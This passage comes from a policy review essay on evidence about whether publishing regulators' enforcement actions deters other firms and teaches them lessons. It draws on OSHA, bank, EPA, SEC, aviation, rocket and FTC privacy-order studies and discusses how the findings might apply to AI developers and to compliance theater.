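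Depositors did react. In the 2019 version, total deposits fell by 3 to 7 percent more after a public order than after a secret one. At banks under a public order, deposits above the insurance limit fell by 25 percent compared with similar banks that had no order, while insured deposits fell by 15 percent. This second comparison is weaker evidence about publicity, since a bank under an order usually has other troubles that might scare depositors. But the larger fall in uninsured deposits makes sense, because only uninsured customers stood to lose their money.

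Banks under public orders raised their capital ratios and the quality of their assets. But they failed 74 percent faster than banks under secret orders, or nearly nine months earlier, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*. Publicity may have destroyed some banks that could have recovered, but it may also have stopped hopeless ones from losing more of their depositors' money.

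Kleymenova and Tomy's method of finding the secret orders may exaggerate the difference. A bank that failed under a secret order before August 1989 would have left no later termination document, so the sample probably misses some of the quickest failures from the secret period. They reduced this problem by limiting the secret period to the last few years before the law and, in later versions of the paper, by adding orders from 1983 and 1984 that they found in the National Archives.

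### What happened to the regulators

The bank study is unusual because it also examines how the regulators behaved. In theory, a regulator might become stricter once its orders are public, to show that it is competent. It might also become more lenient, either avoiding contentious cases so as not to lose in court or leaving some of the monitoring to depositors.

Bank regulators became stricter. In the 2019 version, a bank with given finances was about five times as likely to receive an order in the public period as in the secret one. This number probably overstates the change, because secret orders that ended before the 1989 law took effect are missing from the data. Failures of savings and loan associations were also putting regulators under pressure to act, and the law increased the fines they could impose.

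The more persuasive evidence comes from comparing places. If regulators cared about their public image, they should have changed their behavior most where people were likely to read about them, and Kleymenova and Tomy found that they did. In counties with higher news circulation, regulators became 40 percent more likely to issue an order after the law, and they stepped in 31 percent faster. The crisis and the higher fines would not obviously produce this pattern. The paper's main results also held up when Kleymenova and Tomy checked whether the crisis or competition from savings and loan associations could explain them.

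Regulators also chose their cases differently. Before the law, a bank at the 75th percentile for bad loans and other non-performing assets was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as one at the 25th. Afterwards, it was 1.75 times as likely. Anyone could find these assets in a bank's published accounts, so regulators were apparently giving more weight to problems that outsiders could see. Decisions based on visible problems are easier to defend. But an examiner's main advantage is access to private information, and it would be a loss if publicity led examiners to use it less.

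The orders became 46 percent longer and contained more boilerplate, and readers needed another five and a half years of education to understand them. Kleymenova and Tomy take this as a sign that regulators were protecting their own reputations. Cautious lawyers have good reason to reuse language that nobody has challenged when they know that journalists and other banks' lawyers will read an order. Publication gave other banks many more orders to read, but each order may have taught them less. Technology orders also contain formulaic remedies and may have the same problem.

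The EPA's watch list put public pressure on slow state regulators as well as polluters. States do most of the enforcement under the Clean Air Act, and the EPA listed a facility when its state had been slow to act. Evans and Stafford (2019), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List and federal oversight of state enforcement*, found that the average state regulator acted to keep its facilities off the list, and that enforcement changed more in Texas than in California.

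A state official can keep a plant off the EPA's watch list by making it clean up, by taking formal action a few weeks earlier than planned, or conceivably by not recording a violation. Only some of these make the air cleaner, which makes the results for the facilities harder to interpret. In *The EPA Should Assess the Utility of the Watch List* (2013), the EPA's Office of Inspector General warned that without a proper assessment the agency risked maintaining a tool with "limited transparency and utility to the public". The EPA has since abandoned the list.

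| Study | Named firm | Peers | Regulator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, OSHA press releases | Fewer violations, but weak evidence | 73% fewer violations within 5 km, about 30% within 50 km | Not studied | Covers only unusually large penalties |
| Heese and Leonelli, OSHA press releases | Not studied | 15% more tips for six months | More inspections in response to tips | Named employers also had bigger fines |
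| Evans, EPA watch list | Violation probability down 15–23 points on publication | Not separated | States acted to avoid the list, in a separate study | News coverage at the same time |
| Kleymenova and Tomy, bank orders | Deposits fell; failure came sooner | Not studied | More and earlier orders, with more boilerplate | Banking crisis; missing secret orders |
| Duro, Heese and Ormazabal, SEC letters | Share prices responded more to earnings | Not the main comparison | Not the main comparison | Accounting reforms in the same years |

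### Would publicity work the same way on AI developers?

Johnson's result is the most impressive, but it comes from an industry structure almost the opposite of frontier AI's. OSHA and its state counterparts are responsible for about eight million workplaces and inspected fewer than 1 percent of them in 2016. Many managers had probably never thought much about OSHA until they read about a neighbor's case. A frontier developer already follows its few competitors closely and employs lawyers to watch the regulators, so it would learn less from one more published case.

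The small number of firms also limits how far the effect can spread. Suppose a regulator publicized a case against one of ten developers, and the other nine improved by the same 30 percent as the workplaces within 50 kilometers. By Johnson's formula, the release would be worth about six inspections (9 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48) instead of 210. Six might still be very valuable, since each of these companies may have hundreds of millions of users. But the effect would be nearly impossible to measure, because every AI developer hears about every case, which leaves no comparison group. Johnson had hundreds of groups of peers, some near a publicized workplace and some not.

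Publicity also affects AI developers' reputations differently. OSHA's releases mattered partly because local papers would not otherwise have covered the violations. The number of articles about OSHA violations rose almost one for one with the number of releases, and peers seem to have responded more where the main newspaper was small. AI developers have national or global reputations, and reporters pursue them without prompting, as they did over the FTC's subpoenas. A published outcome is therefore unlikely to make the public much more aware that a developer is in trouble. It could add facts the regulator had checked, including the technical cause, which journalists usually cannot establish.

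Perhaps the biggest difference is that an AI company's violations are hard to see. An OSHA inspector can walk around a factory and notice a missing guardrail, but a developer's mistake might be a test it ran carelessly or a warning it ignored. The deterrence condition implies that if the chance of being caught is small, even the threat of a very embarrassing press release will not justify an expensive precaution. The bank study raises another concern. If publicity pushes regulators toward problems outsiders can observe, an AI regulator might spend its time on chatbots that say offensive things in public and neglect weak security that only insiders know about.

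Employees could make up for some of this, because they can see what inspectors and customers cannot. Heese and Leonelli's findings may therefore be more relevant to AI than Johnson's. A published case that explains the failure and tells staff at other companies where to report similar problems might bring a regulator tips it could not get otherwise. AI engineers rarely have unions, which seem to have been important in both OSHA studies. But they have scarce skills and can often find another job quickly, so they may have comparable leverage. In the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), Johnson pointed to employees of companies such as Google who use social media to publicize bad practices. It is unclear whether this would have the same effect as a union, and staff with valuable shares in their employer may be reluctant to hurt it.

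Customers are a less reliable source of pressure. Uninsured depositors had their savings at risk and could easily move them to another bank. Someone who uses a free chatbot may have little idea whether a published failure affects them, and the people harmed by an AI system are often not its users. Some users will stay because their work depends on the product or because they assume the alternatives are no safer. Business customers are more like Starbucks, which could drop a supplier within a week, though a company that has built its own software around one model would find switching harder. Investors may be the closest match to the depositors, especially once a developer sells shares to the public.

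The regulator's response is probably the finding that applies most easily to AI, because it depends on officials caring about their reputations, and officials who police AI get plenty of attention. Publication might well make them act sooner. But most US banks were small and had to keep working with their examiners, while the largest AI developers can afford to litigate for years, as Amazon did in Luxembourg. An agency that expects a well-funded public appeal could become more cautious and bring fewer cases.

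Johnson's results apply much better to businesses that buy AI than to those that develop it. Many retailers use face-matching cameras, and they often care about their local reputation. An inspector could check whether they test the software or train their staff. A regulator could also run its own experiment here by setting an unannounced penalty cutoff for press releases, as OSHA did, and then inspecting other retailers nearby to see whether they had started counting false alarms.

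## Whether firms learn from other firms' failures

The workplaces in Johnson's study seem to have become safer mostly because managers feared the kind of bad press a neighbor had received. Fear can make a firm more careful without teaching it anything about the failure. Vicarious learning requires someone at another firm to notice the case, judge it relevant, find out what caused the failure, and then change something.

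A firm must complete all four of these steps to learn anything useful. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of the firms that reach each step complete it. Only about 13 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) would then change their practice. If a regulator publicized the case so widely that every firm noticed it, the figure would rise to only about 22 percent. This example is simplified, since a firm that takes one step seriously will probably take the next one seriously too. Still, more publicity may do little for learning if firms mostly get stuck at later steps.

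### Noticing a case

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, studied how widely news of a penalty spreads. They chose eight serious pollution cases that the EPA announced in the second half of 2000. They telephoned facilities in the same industry and area as each offender and interviewed the person responsible for environmental compliance at 233 of them.

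Only 42 percent of these people recognized the case from their own industry, even after the interviewer described it. Far more, 89 percent, could remember at least one fine against another company. But they had a poor idea of how common fines were. The median respondent recalled eight in the whole country over the previous year or two, while 31 companies received fines in Louisiana alone in a single year.

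One reason is that a regulator's announcement often does not become news. Thornton and colleagues searched for coverage of 40 EPA press releases and found that only ten led to 16 or more stories. A case apparently needed a fine above $4 million or a jail sentence of more than 41 months to get that much coverage. A case with a modest penalty would probably have reached few readers, even if its cause was instructive.

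Respondents who spent more of their time on environmental work were more likely to recognize the case. About 70 percent of the surveyed facilities had fewer than 100 employees, so the results apply better to a shop that has bought face-matching cameras than to a frontier developer.

Firms can also hear about a case from a service provider they already use. Bills and colleagues found that the lessons of the SEC's comment letters spread among clients of the same audit office. An auditor who has seen one client receive a letter can warn other clients. Cloud providers and outside testing companies could conceivably do the same for AI developers, if their contracts allow them to share what they learn.

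*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) showed that firms may learn the wrong lesson when failures stay hidden. Suppose that 100 firms use a cautious method and earn 10 each. Another 100 use a risky method, and half of them earn 20 while the other half earn nothing and close. The two methods are equally profitable on average, but among the surviving firms, the risky ones earn twice as much. Denrell wrote about companies that disappear, but hidden incidents at surviving companies could mislead in the same way. A developer that skips a safety test and hides the resulting accident will look faster than its rivals and just as safe.

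### Judging whether it is relevant

A manager who notices a case may still decide that it doesn't apply to their firm. Banks seem to have learned most from local trouble. *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) found that when other banks or thrifts (savings institutions) failed or nearly failed, an American commercial bank's chances of survival improved more if the trouble was local than if it was distant. Kim and Miner's explanation is that local experience is easier to find out about and apply.

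Survival is an imperfect measure of learning, because a local bank's failure also helps the remaining banks by removing a competitor and freeing up its customers. But Kim and Miner found that near-failures helped other banks survive at least as much as failures did. Since a bank that nearly fails stays in business, weaker competition cannot be the whole explanation.

Companies also respond selectively when investors sue a competitor over its disclosures. According to *Spillover Effects in Disclosure-Related Securities Litigation* (2019), other companies in the industry then publish more earnings and sales forecasts, but mainly if the case eventually settles. Settled cases are the ones that cost companies money, so managers can apparently tell early which lawsuits are serious.

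Thornton and colleagues similarly found that managers who could describe particular examples of penalties against other firms were more likely to report that their facility had taken action in response. Each example a manager could describe, up to two, multiplied the odds of action by about 2.7. Recognizing the EPA's case or recalling a larger number of fines made no significant difference. The association could partly reflect conscientious managers both remembering more cases and acting more often.

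The managers who thought detection and a fine more likely were no more likely to report taking action. The usual theory of deterrence would predict otherwise, because it holds that examples prompt action by making managers think they are more likely to be caught. Thornton and colleagues concluded that a published penalty works mostly as a reminder. Most firms already intend to obey the law, and a competitor's fine prompts them to check that they are complying. It also reassures them that competitors who cheat don't get away with it.

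This may be less true of AI, because a case cannot remind managers of a duty that nobody has defined yet. Thornton and colleagues studied rules that American regulators had enforced seriously for more than 25 years, and they warned that individual cases could matter more in a newer system.

Readers can also judge a case irrelevant because of how the regulator presents it. Van Erp (2011), in *Naming without shaming*, studied the Dutch financial market, where regulators published sanctions with the firm's name but used them as technical guidance, without trying to shame anyone. Publication did deter other financial intermediaries, and it had much less effect on firms in the capital market. Yet van Erp concluded that in both markets it weakened the impact of enforcement:

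- Capital market firms came away thinking that the offenses were not very serious and that the regulator was powerless.
- Intermediaries saw publication as a public shaming, although the regulator had not meant it as one, and some became defiant.

Publication could both deter intermediaries and make them defiant, perhaps because a firm can avoid the offense it has read about and still resent the regulator enough to cooperate less on everything else. In a later article, *Messy Business*, van Erp (2013) found that the media described financial offenses as a gray area and treated sanctions as a power struggle between the firm and the regulator. That framing focuses readers on who is winning and gives them little reason to check their own procedures.

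Van Erp suggests that published sanctions could guide firms better if they contained a moral message instead of technical instruction. A compliance manager who reads only that a firm broke a particular rule learns neither how it happened nor why it mattered. The EPA survey suggests that harm is easy to remember. Among respondents who could describe a case, 97 percent remembered the offense and 83 percent the penalty, and one recalled that dumping in a creek "killed bunches of fish". Engineers may still need the technical cause, and a regulator can describe it together with the harm, as the FTC did when it reported the search of an 11-year-old girl and Rite Aid's failure to count false alarms.

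### Finding the cause

The causes of aviation accidents are unusually well documented because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and publishes its findings. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) used these reports to study 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997.

Some of these accidents had a single cause, as in 1995, when severe turbulence badly injured a Delta flight attendant who had not sat down despite the pilot's warning. Others had several causes. In a 1997 Southwest accident, an engine sucked in birds, the pilot aborted the takeoff improperly, and a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, consulting the other attendants or finding out where the suspected fire was. The airline had also failed to give every crew member teamwork training.

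Haunschild and Sullivan sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured their variety with the formula

H = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with one cause scores 0. Two mechanical errors and a pilot error score 0.64, while one mechanical, one pilot and one maintenance error score 1.10. They then checked whether airlines whose accidents over the previous three years had more varied causes went on to have fewer of them.

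Haunschild and Sullivan found that an airline whose individual accidents had causes one standard deviation more varied had about 0.9 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4. The difference was 1.7 when they pooled all of an airline's accidents and measured the variety across them. Pilot errors also became less common.

Their explanation is that a simple accident lets an airline blame the pilot and stop looking. One executive told them about two seemingly unrelated accidents within a year. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the second, a maintenance crew forgot to replace engine covers, and the engines lost their oil in flight. The airline had to investigate both before it saw that its pressure for on-time departures had made everyone hurry. Either accident alone would probably have led to a reprimand or a new checklist.

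Repeated single-cause airline accidents reduced later single-cause accidents of the same type, but did not prevent accidents in which that cause combined with others. A narrow lesson can therefore keep an airline from repeating the same accident but leave it exposed to others.

These results concern an airline's own accidents, so they are only indirect evidence that firms learn from each other's failures. The study's one result on the experience of others is that accident rates at airlines flying many types of aircraft fell as the whole industry accumulated more miles. It found no such effect at airlines with simpler fleets. Bigger, more complicated airlines may have had departments that studied other carriers' accidents. But miles flown also rise as technology and regulation improve, so this is weak evidence that airlines learned from reports of each other's accidents.

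Organizations also look for the cause of a failure more thoroughly when the outcome is worse. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated very little. The same kind of event destroyed Columbia the next year, and investigators then went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. This example comes from strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, which summarizes *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010). *Failing to Learn?* found that organizations launching rockets learned more from failures than from successes, but learned little from small failures and near misses.

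This appears to conflict with Kim and Miner, who found that other banks learned more from a bank's near-failure than from its failure. The results probably differ because "near-failure" means something different in each industry. A bank's near-collapse is an obvious crisis, and others can see how the bank recovered, whereas a rocket that almost fails still reaches orbit, so the launch is recorded as a success. A near miss may therefore be very useful to other firms, but only if someone has recognized it as a failure and explained how the firm recovered.

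### Changing practice

A firm can know about a problem and its solution and still do nothing. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector in 1995. Air France had not made them, according to Haunschild and Sullivan. Both airlines flew Concordes, so Air France could hardly have doubted that the recommendation was relevant.

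In the EPA survey, 63 percent of facilities said they had at some point taken action after hearing about a penalty elsewhere. The most common response was reviewing existing programs, which 57 percent had done, while only 32 percent had installed new equipment. Thornton and colleagues estimate that between 10 and 20 percent of facilities responded to the specific case the interviewers asked about. Since 42 percent recognized that case, perhaps a quarter to a half of those who recognized it acted on it. The estimate relies on several assumptions, and nobody inspected the facilities to confirm that the new equipment existed.

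Data on pollution are more encouraging. Shimshack and Ward (2005) compared fines against American paper mills with later violations of water pollution limits. They estimated that a fine reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year, mostly because mills that had not been fined also improved. This fits Johnson's findings on press releases. However, the fine may have deterred the other mills only because they concluded that the regulator had become tougher, without their studying the case or learning anything from it.

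Whether a firm acts freely may also affect how much it learns. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, compared carmakers' voluntary recalls with those the government had ordered. The carmakers learned more from the voluntary ones, judging by their later recalls. One theory is that people analyze a problem more seriously when the decision is theirs, and that an order makes them defensive. Alternatively, companies willing to recall cars voluntarily may already have been better at finding faults.

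Haunschild and Rhee also studied carmakers' own recalls. But a firm that reads about a rival's failure can normally ignore it, so any response is voluntary. If a regulator turned each published case into a new industry-wide requirement, more firms would respond, but some might analyze the problem less carefully.

The rocket study provides the most direct evidence that learning from others reduces failures. Madsen and Desai examined more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which over 400 failed. They report "strong evidence that organizations learn by observing their own and others' failures" (quoted in Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate failure part 1*, 2012), but found no significant learning from anyone's successes. Rocket failures are "high profile and hard to conceal", according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure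 than success* (2010), so other launch organizations could hardly miss them, but an AI company can hide its mistakes much more easily.

The usual statistical method in this kind of research can show learning from failure where there was none. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated 1,000 results with a constant 1 percent chance of failure, so there was nothing to learn. The method, which predicts each result from the number of past successes and failures, still showed strong "learning" from failure. When they repeated this with 1,000 random data sets, most of the estimates looked statistically significant.

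The results that come after exactly two failures show why. They must be a run of successes that ends with the third failure. The failure always comes after the largest number of successes in that run, so success seems to make failure more likely. The real risk has not changed, so the method offsets this apparent effect by making past failures seem to reduce the risk.

Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's paper and Haunschild and Sullivan's among those that use similar models, but they did not reanalyze either. When they applied a better method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that a failed operation improved the results of the next few. In some versions of the analysis, a failure made another one more likely.

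The criticism applies most directly to Madsen and Desai's claim that organizations learned from their own failures. It probably affects Haunschild and Sullivan's main result less, because that result is about the variety of accident causes, not the number of accidents. The finding that organizations learned from others' rocket failures may also be less affected, because a launch organization's own results don't determine how often its rivals fail. But the total number of failures by others can only rise over time, and rocket engineering was improving throughout the period, so some of what looks like learning from others may be general progress.

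### Does changed text mean changed conduct?

It is much easier to show that companies change their documents after a rival gets into trouble. American companies must include a section on their main business risks in their annual reports, and the SEC sometimes sends a letter questioning it. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies that had received no letter rewrote more of this section the following year if the SEC had commented on the industry leader, a close rival or many companies in the industry.

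After the SEC commented on the industry leader's risk disclosures, other companies included more information specific to themselves, rather than simply copying one another. They were then less likely to receive a comment on their own risk disclosures. Brown and colleagues isolated the company-specific information by removing wording that was common across the industry or the whole market.

These companies clearly completed the first three steps of noticing the letter, deciding it was relevant and working out what the SEC had disliked. They also changed their practice, at least in how they write risk disclosures. That has some value because investors get better information. It might occasionally make a company safer too, if someone has to find out how well its backup systems work to describe them.

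But a company can describe a weakness accurately and specifically without fixing it. The drop in SEC comments isn't evidence that companies fixed their weaknesses, because the SEC was reviewing the same text the companies had learned to improve. To rule out compliance theater, a researcher would have to check the new text against evidence from outside the document, such as whether companies that began to describe their dependence on a single supplier later found a second one.

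The same caution applies to what companies write about AI. Between 2019 and 2024, the amount that S&P 500 companies wrote about AI in their annual reports rose by about 700 percent, and by 2024 most of it was in the section on risks, according to *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026). By then companies were using more AI and more of them faced lawsuits over it, so they had good reasons to write about it whether or not they had tested their systems more carefully. No study yet seems to link one company's published AI failure to the rate of similar failures at others.

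### Which features of a published case help?

The best-supported finding is that firms respond more to failures at firms like their own. Banks benefited most from trouble in their own area, companies rewrote their risk disclosures after a close rival received a letter, and the workplaces in Johnson's study improved only when the publicized employer was in their own sector. However, a case involving a similar firm is also more frightening, so these results don't separate learning from deterrence. A regulator that withholds a firm's name can preserve much of the benefit by describing the firm's size, its line of business and the kind of system it was using.

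The evidence for publishing the technical cause is more indirect, because the airline study measured what airlines learned from their own accidents. It suggests that a case is more useful if it covers several causes, including pressure from management, and not just the last employee's mistake. Variety in causes across accidents mattered more than variety within one, so readers may learn more from a collection of cases than from any single report. For example, they could notice that rushed launch dates had contributed to otherwise unrelated failures.

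The Dutch case shows that more detail is not always better. A few facts about who was harmed may do more to convince a manager that the case is important than another page on the rule the firm broke. The engineer who has to prevent the same failure needs more detail on the rule than on the harm, so a regulator may have to write for both.

None of these studies compared early publication with late publication, but Madsen and Desai estimated that after one year organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures and 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If knowledge kept fading at the same rate, about 63 percent of a lesson from failure would remain after four years. A late report can therefore still be worth reading, and the main harm from delay is the failures that happen in the meantime. This may be too optimistic for AI, where a lesson can become obsolete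 when companies replace the system it was about.

How much weight each finding deserves depends on whose failure the researchers studied and what they measured afterwards:

| Study | Whose trouble | What the researchers measured | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton and colleagues | Other firms' penalties | What managers remembered and said they did | Self-reports |
| van Erp | Other firms' sanctions | How firms saw the publications | Perceptions |
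| Kim and Miner | Other banks and thrifts | Whether banks survived | Outcome |
| Haunschild and Sullivan | Mostly an airline's own accidents | Accidents and incidents per departure | Outcome |
| Haunschild and Rhee | A carmaker's own recalls | Later recalls | Outcome, partly under the regulator's control |
| Madsen and Desai | Own and others' launches | Launch failures | Outcome, with doubtful statistics |
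| Shimshack and Ward | Fines on the same and other mills | Pollution violations | Outcome |
| Brown and colleagues | SEC letters to other firms | Text of risk disclosures | Documents |
| *Spillover Effects in Disclosure-Related Securities Litigation* | Lawsuits against other firms | Number of forecasts | Documents |

Only the studies of banks, rockets and paper mills measured outcomes after trouble at other organizations, as Johnson's study did for workplaces. They provide little evidence about what managers read or which practices they changed. The survey and the disclosure study provide more evidence about those steps, but they don't show whether the firms became safer.

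## Whether published technology orders spread safety practice or paperwork

Companies that rewrote their risk disclosures after the SEC questioned a rival may have learned only how to write a disclosure. Orders against technology companies raise a similar doubt, because many require a company to write a privacy or security program and hire an outside assessor to certify it. Another company that reads such an order might start protecting its users better, or it might only write a similar program.

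### Settlements that lawyers read as case law

Solove and Hartzog (2014) made the best-known case for optimism in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*. They argued that the FTC's privacy settlements work much like common law, which judges build one case at a time by following earlier decisions. But judges had almost no part in the FTC's version. Of the 154 complaints Solove and Hartzog reviewed, all but six came with a settlement, and they found only one case that had led to a judicial opinion.

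The FTC relies on cases because Congress made it very hard for the agency to write general rules about unfair practices. It publishes each complaint with the settlement, so readers can match the alleged conduct to the remedy. It also seldom departs far from its earlier cases, so they help predict the next one. Lawyers warn their clients about conduct that has already got someone into trouble. Toby Levin, who worked at the FTC from 1984 to 2005, told Solove and Hartzog that the audience for an order was "every similarly situated company". She said the FTC might bring more cases or send warning letters if an order did not get enough attention.

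The evidence for this comes largely from privacy lawyers and former FTC officials, whose job is to read or write these orders. It shows convincingly that lawyers notice the cases and consider them relevant. *What FTC enforcement actions teach us* (2018), a guide for privacy professionals, infers compliance steps from four years of complaints and settlements. But none of this shows what engineers did after lawyers gave their advice. Levin herself expected only "the more responsible companies" to act.

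Some evidence suggests that the FTC's published positions have limited influence on companies. Marotta-Wurgler (2016), in *Understanding Privacy Policies*, examined 261 privacy policies and found that the average one complied with 39 percent of the guidelines the FTC had issued in 2012. This does not directly test Solove and Hartzog's claim, because the guidelines were voluntary and orders may carry more weight. Still, a privacy policy is the document lawyers control most directly, so one might have expected a higher figure.

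Companies also learn less about difficult cases from settlements than from court decisions. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff "wouldn't bring a close case". The published orders therefore mostly describe clear failures, and a company with a borderline practice has little to compare it with.

### Deleting models trained on unlawfully obtained data

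One remedy is distinctive enough to trace across orders. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's analysis of the case, the company switched on face recognition for most users without asking them and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The FTC also said that Everalbum had on four occasions used images from users' photos to develop face recognition technology, and had sold one version of it to other businesses.

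The final order of May 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had left, and also the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos. A trained model works without the photos it learned from, so a company that deletes only the photos keeps most of what it gained. Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous* reports that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the order "an important course correction" because earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep technology improved with illegally obtained data.

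The FTC had included algorithms in a deletion order once before, in December 2019, but that order was against Cambridge Analytica, which was already bankrupt. After Everalbum it used the remedy regularly:

| Company | Year | Data at issue | What the company had to delete besides data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW International (Kurbo) | 2022 | Children's details from a weight-loss app | Algorithms derived from them |
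| Edmodo | 2023 | Pupils' details from a teaching platform | Models and algorithms developed with them |
| Ring | 2023 | Customers' home videos | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Shoppers' faces | Algorithms developed from the images |
| Avast | 2024 | Web browsing records | Products and algorithms derived from them |

This is good evidence that the FTC copies its own remedies. It is much harder to tell whether companies changed their practice. Law firms noticed, and Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data* explained the terms of the Everalbum order to clients. But a company that wanted to learn from the case would keep a record of which data went into which model, so that it could retrain without any unlawfully acquired data, and outsiders rarely see such records.

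Facebook's behavior suggests that the copying may have been limited. In November 2021, six months after the Everalbum order, Facebook announced that it would stop recognizing faces in users' photos and delete more than a billion face templates. The New York Times reported that the company would keep DeepFace, the software behind the system. Facebook had just paid 650 million dollars to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data, which is a more obvious reason for deleting the templates than the order against Everalbum, a small photo app.

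MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that Everalbum had separate procedures for users in Illinois, Texas and Washington, the states with laws on biometric privacy. The company apparently changed its product where a statute required it, but did not do the same elsewhere in response to the FTC's existing case law.

The Everalbum case is also a rare chance to see what a company reports after a deletion order. The FTC promised to publish the company's compliance report after a privacy group asked it to (World Privacy Forum, *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*). Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, signed the report in May 2022. The company said that it had sent the FTC sworn confirmation of each deletion on time, and that none of the technology it sold had been trained on data from the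 Ever app. It said it now trained its models on public datasets, images of consenting employees, and images from suppliers whose contracts required them to get consent.

A rival could learn from this that a face recognition company can stay in business without its users' photos, but not which models Paravision had deleted, how it had identified them, or how much accuracy it had lost. The report is ten pages long, followed by about thirty forms that staff signed to acknowledge receiving a copy of the order. The forms are a small example of the problem, because they prove that staff received the order but provide no information about the models.

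### LabMD and the move to specific requirements

Until 2018 the FTC's security orders were rather vague. A typical one required a "comprehensive" program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. That changed with the case of LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory.

Someone had installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer, against LabMD's policy. The manager had shared her documents folder, which exposed a 1,718-page file with the details of 9,300 people to anyone on the file-sharing network. A security company downloaded the file, tried to sell LabMD its services, and later arranged for the FTC to receive a copy. The FTC decided that LabMD's security had been unreasonable as a whole and ordered it to build a reasonable security program.

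The order appears in full in the Eleventh Circuit's *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), which struck it down. The judges assumed that LabMD had broken the law and objected only to the remedy. They imagined the FTC returning to court and claiming that LabMD's program lacked some safeguard, x. An expert for the FTC would testify that a reasonable program needs x, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD would disagree. Since the order never mentioned x, a judge would have no way to choose between them. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was managing the company. The Eleventh Circuit therefore held that the FTC could not enforce an order to meet an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

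The ruling put the FTC's standard wording at risk, including the wording in its orders against Google and Facebook. Smith (2020), in *New and improved FTC data security orders*, described the agency's response. Andrew Smith, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, pointed to seven orders from 2019 that differed from the older ones in three ways:

- They still required a general program, but added particular safeguards that addressed the failures in the complaint, such as encryption, access controls, software updates and yearly staff training.
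- Assessors had to identify the evidence behind their conclusions and keep their working papers for the FTC, which could reject an assessor every two years.
- The company had to present its program to its board each year, and a senior officer had to certify compliance.

*The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (Sperry, 2020) argues that the changes fixed only a small part of the problem with the FTC's case law, and four lawyers titled their article *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved* (Meal, Visser and colleagues, 2020). But the FTC has a good reason to keep its orders partly vague, because they often last twenty years and a list of safeguards from 2019 may be outdated by 2039. An Atlantic Council review of 47 cases found that the newer orders combine general and specific duties so that they can outlast changes in technology.

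For other companies, the specific duties are a clear improvement. An engineer who reads that a firm failed to encrypt its customers' records, and must now do so, knows what to check. But a specific duty can be as empty as a general one, especially when it lacks a definite test like whether encryption works. A company can meet a duty to train its staff every year by sending them a video they don't watch. LabMD's very specific rule against programs like LimeWire did not help it.

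The evidence for involving senior managers is also weaker than Smith suggested. He cited a study as showing that breaches became 35 percent less likely when a company's security chief belonged to top management. According to the quotation in his footnote, the study measured *reports* of breaches. Some of the difference could arise because companies with powerful executives disclose less, or because careful companies both promote their security chiefs and have better security.

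### How a legal duty turns into a symbol

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the most influential account of compliance theater by studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. In a 1992 article based on a survey of 346 organizations, and more fully in her book *Working Law* (2016), she described a process that goes roughly as follows:

1. Congress passes a broad law, such as a ban on discrimination, without specifying what an employer must do to comply.
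2. Lawyers and personnel managers warn employers about the risk and recommend visible responses, such as an equal opportunity office, a written policy or a complaints procedure.
3. Employers copy these from each other because having them looks like compliance.
4. Managers run them in ways that suit the business, for example by treating a discrimination complaint as a personality clash.
5. Judges see the same policies and offices everywhere and begin to accept them as evidence that an employer obeyed the law.

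Edelman accepted that some such offices changed how employers behaved, but she argued that an employer gets much of the legal benefit even when its office changes nothing. This complicates Solove and Hartzog's argument, because the lawyers who spread the FTC's orders are the same sort of people who spread symbols in Edelman's account. Their clients can copy the written program in an order much more easily than whatever would have prevented the failure.

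The last step has a close parallel at the FTC. In 2015 LifeLock, which sells protection against identity theft, agreed to pay $100 million over charges that it had violated an earlier order. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the FTC should not fault a company's security after an outside assessor had approved it. Her colleagues outvoted her, but if her view had prevailed, an assessor's certificate would have become a defense against evidence of actual failures.

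Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied Edelman's theory to privacy by interviewing engineers, lawyers and privacy staff at technology companies. He reported the results in several works, including *Industry Unbound* (2021). Many of the engineers he met thought privacy meant giving users a notice or keeping hackers out. They often designed products with little input from privacy staff and treated the privacy review as a form to fill in before launch.

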